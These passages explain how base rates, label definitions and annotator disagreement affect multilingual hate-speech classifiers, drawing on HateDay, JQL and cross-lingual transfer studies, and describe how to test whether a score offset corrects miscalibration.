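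To keep their scoring models from favouring common scores, they also trained versions on samples with the scores spread as evenly as possible within each language. With their chosen encoder, this changed the average correlation with human scores by less than 0.02. The small change is unsurprising because they calculated the correlation separately in each language, and adding a constant to all of a language's predicted scores doesn't affect it.

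JQL selects pages by percentile instead of a fixed score, because its three scoring models ranked the pages in largely the same order but gave scores at different levels. This works well for choosing training text but would be a poor way to detect harm. If the company flagged the top 5% of prompts in each language, then even with a perfect ranking, it would miss half of the harmful English prompts, and 60% of the Hindi prompts it flagged would be harmless.

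*HateDay* is better evidence of real rates because it uses random samples of 20,000 tweets per language and one set of guidelines. It found about 200 hateful tweets in German (1.0%) and 60 in Indonesian (0.3%), a difference too large to be chance. But different people labelled each language, and part of the difference could come from the German team counting more borderline tweets as hateful.

The rates also depend on how hate is defined. Attacks on political groups make up 66% of the German hate. If a platform's policy doesn't cover them, the German rate falls to about 0.34%. The Indonesian rate would also fall, since political hate is common there, so the gap might shrink or persist.

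### When the label means something different

The correction formula assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless texts have changed, so it doesn't apply when the definition of harmful changes. *HateDay* gives "Greens are vermin" as an example of a hateful German tweet. Under a policy that doesn't cover politics, tweets like this would no longer count as hateful, and the rate of hate in German would fall. Lowering all German scores to match the new rate would lower the scores of attacks on religious groups by the same amount, so the classifier would miss more of the hate that the policy does cover. To adapt the classifier to the new policy, the developer has to relabel the German texts and retrain.

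The datasets that Bokaei and colleagues combined also use different definitions of hate. The Turkish definition requires an attack, threat or incitement based on an identifying trait, while the Urdu one includes profanity and insults aimed at individuals. Bokaei and colleagues kept only the labels for hate and consider most of the definitions broadly consistent, but they acknowledge that differences in annotation may affect their results.

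Their experiments suggest that the languages differ in more than their base rates. A model trained only on Persian had an F1 of 80 on Persian. A model trained on 2,000 texts from each of the 14 languages, half of them hateful in each language, had an F1 of only 67 on Persian. Language-label skew can't explain the drop because the pooled data had none, and neither can a lack of Persian data, because the pool contained nearly all the Persian training texts. Training on Persian together with Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian gave an F1 of 83, although the researchers chose the groups of languages after seeing which ones worked well together. Conflicting labels or different ways of expressing hate could explain this pattern.

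They read individual examples and found that detection of explicit hate transfers well between distant languages, but detection of hateful allusions often doesn't. A model trained on Spanish recognised crude sexist insults in Chinese, but missed a remark that disparaged women by blaming the family of an emperor's consort for ruining his reputation. Raising all Chinese scores enough to catch that remark would also flag many harmless ones about history.

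Sometimes native speakers dispute the label. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, French annotators called 55% of the statements labelled harmless hateful. An offset can make a classifier agree with the official labels more often even if those labels are wrong.

A developer can check whether an offset is enough by having native speakers label texts from actual use at several score levels, then comparing the share of positives at each level with the corrected probabilities. If the gap in log-odds is about the same at every level, the assumed base rate is probably wrong and a new offset will fix it. If the gap changes with the score, or if the mistakes cluster around particular topics or expressions, the developer needs new labels or new training examples.
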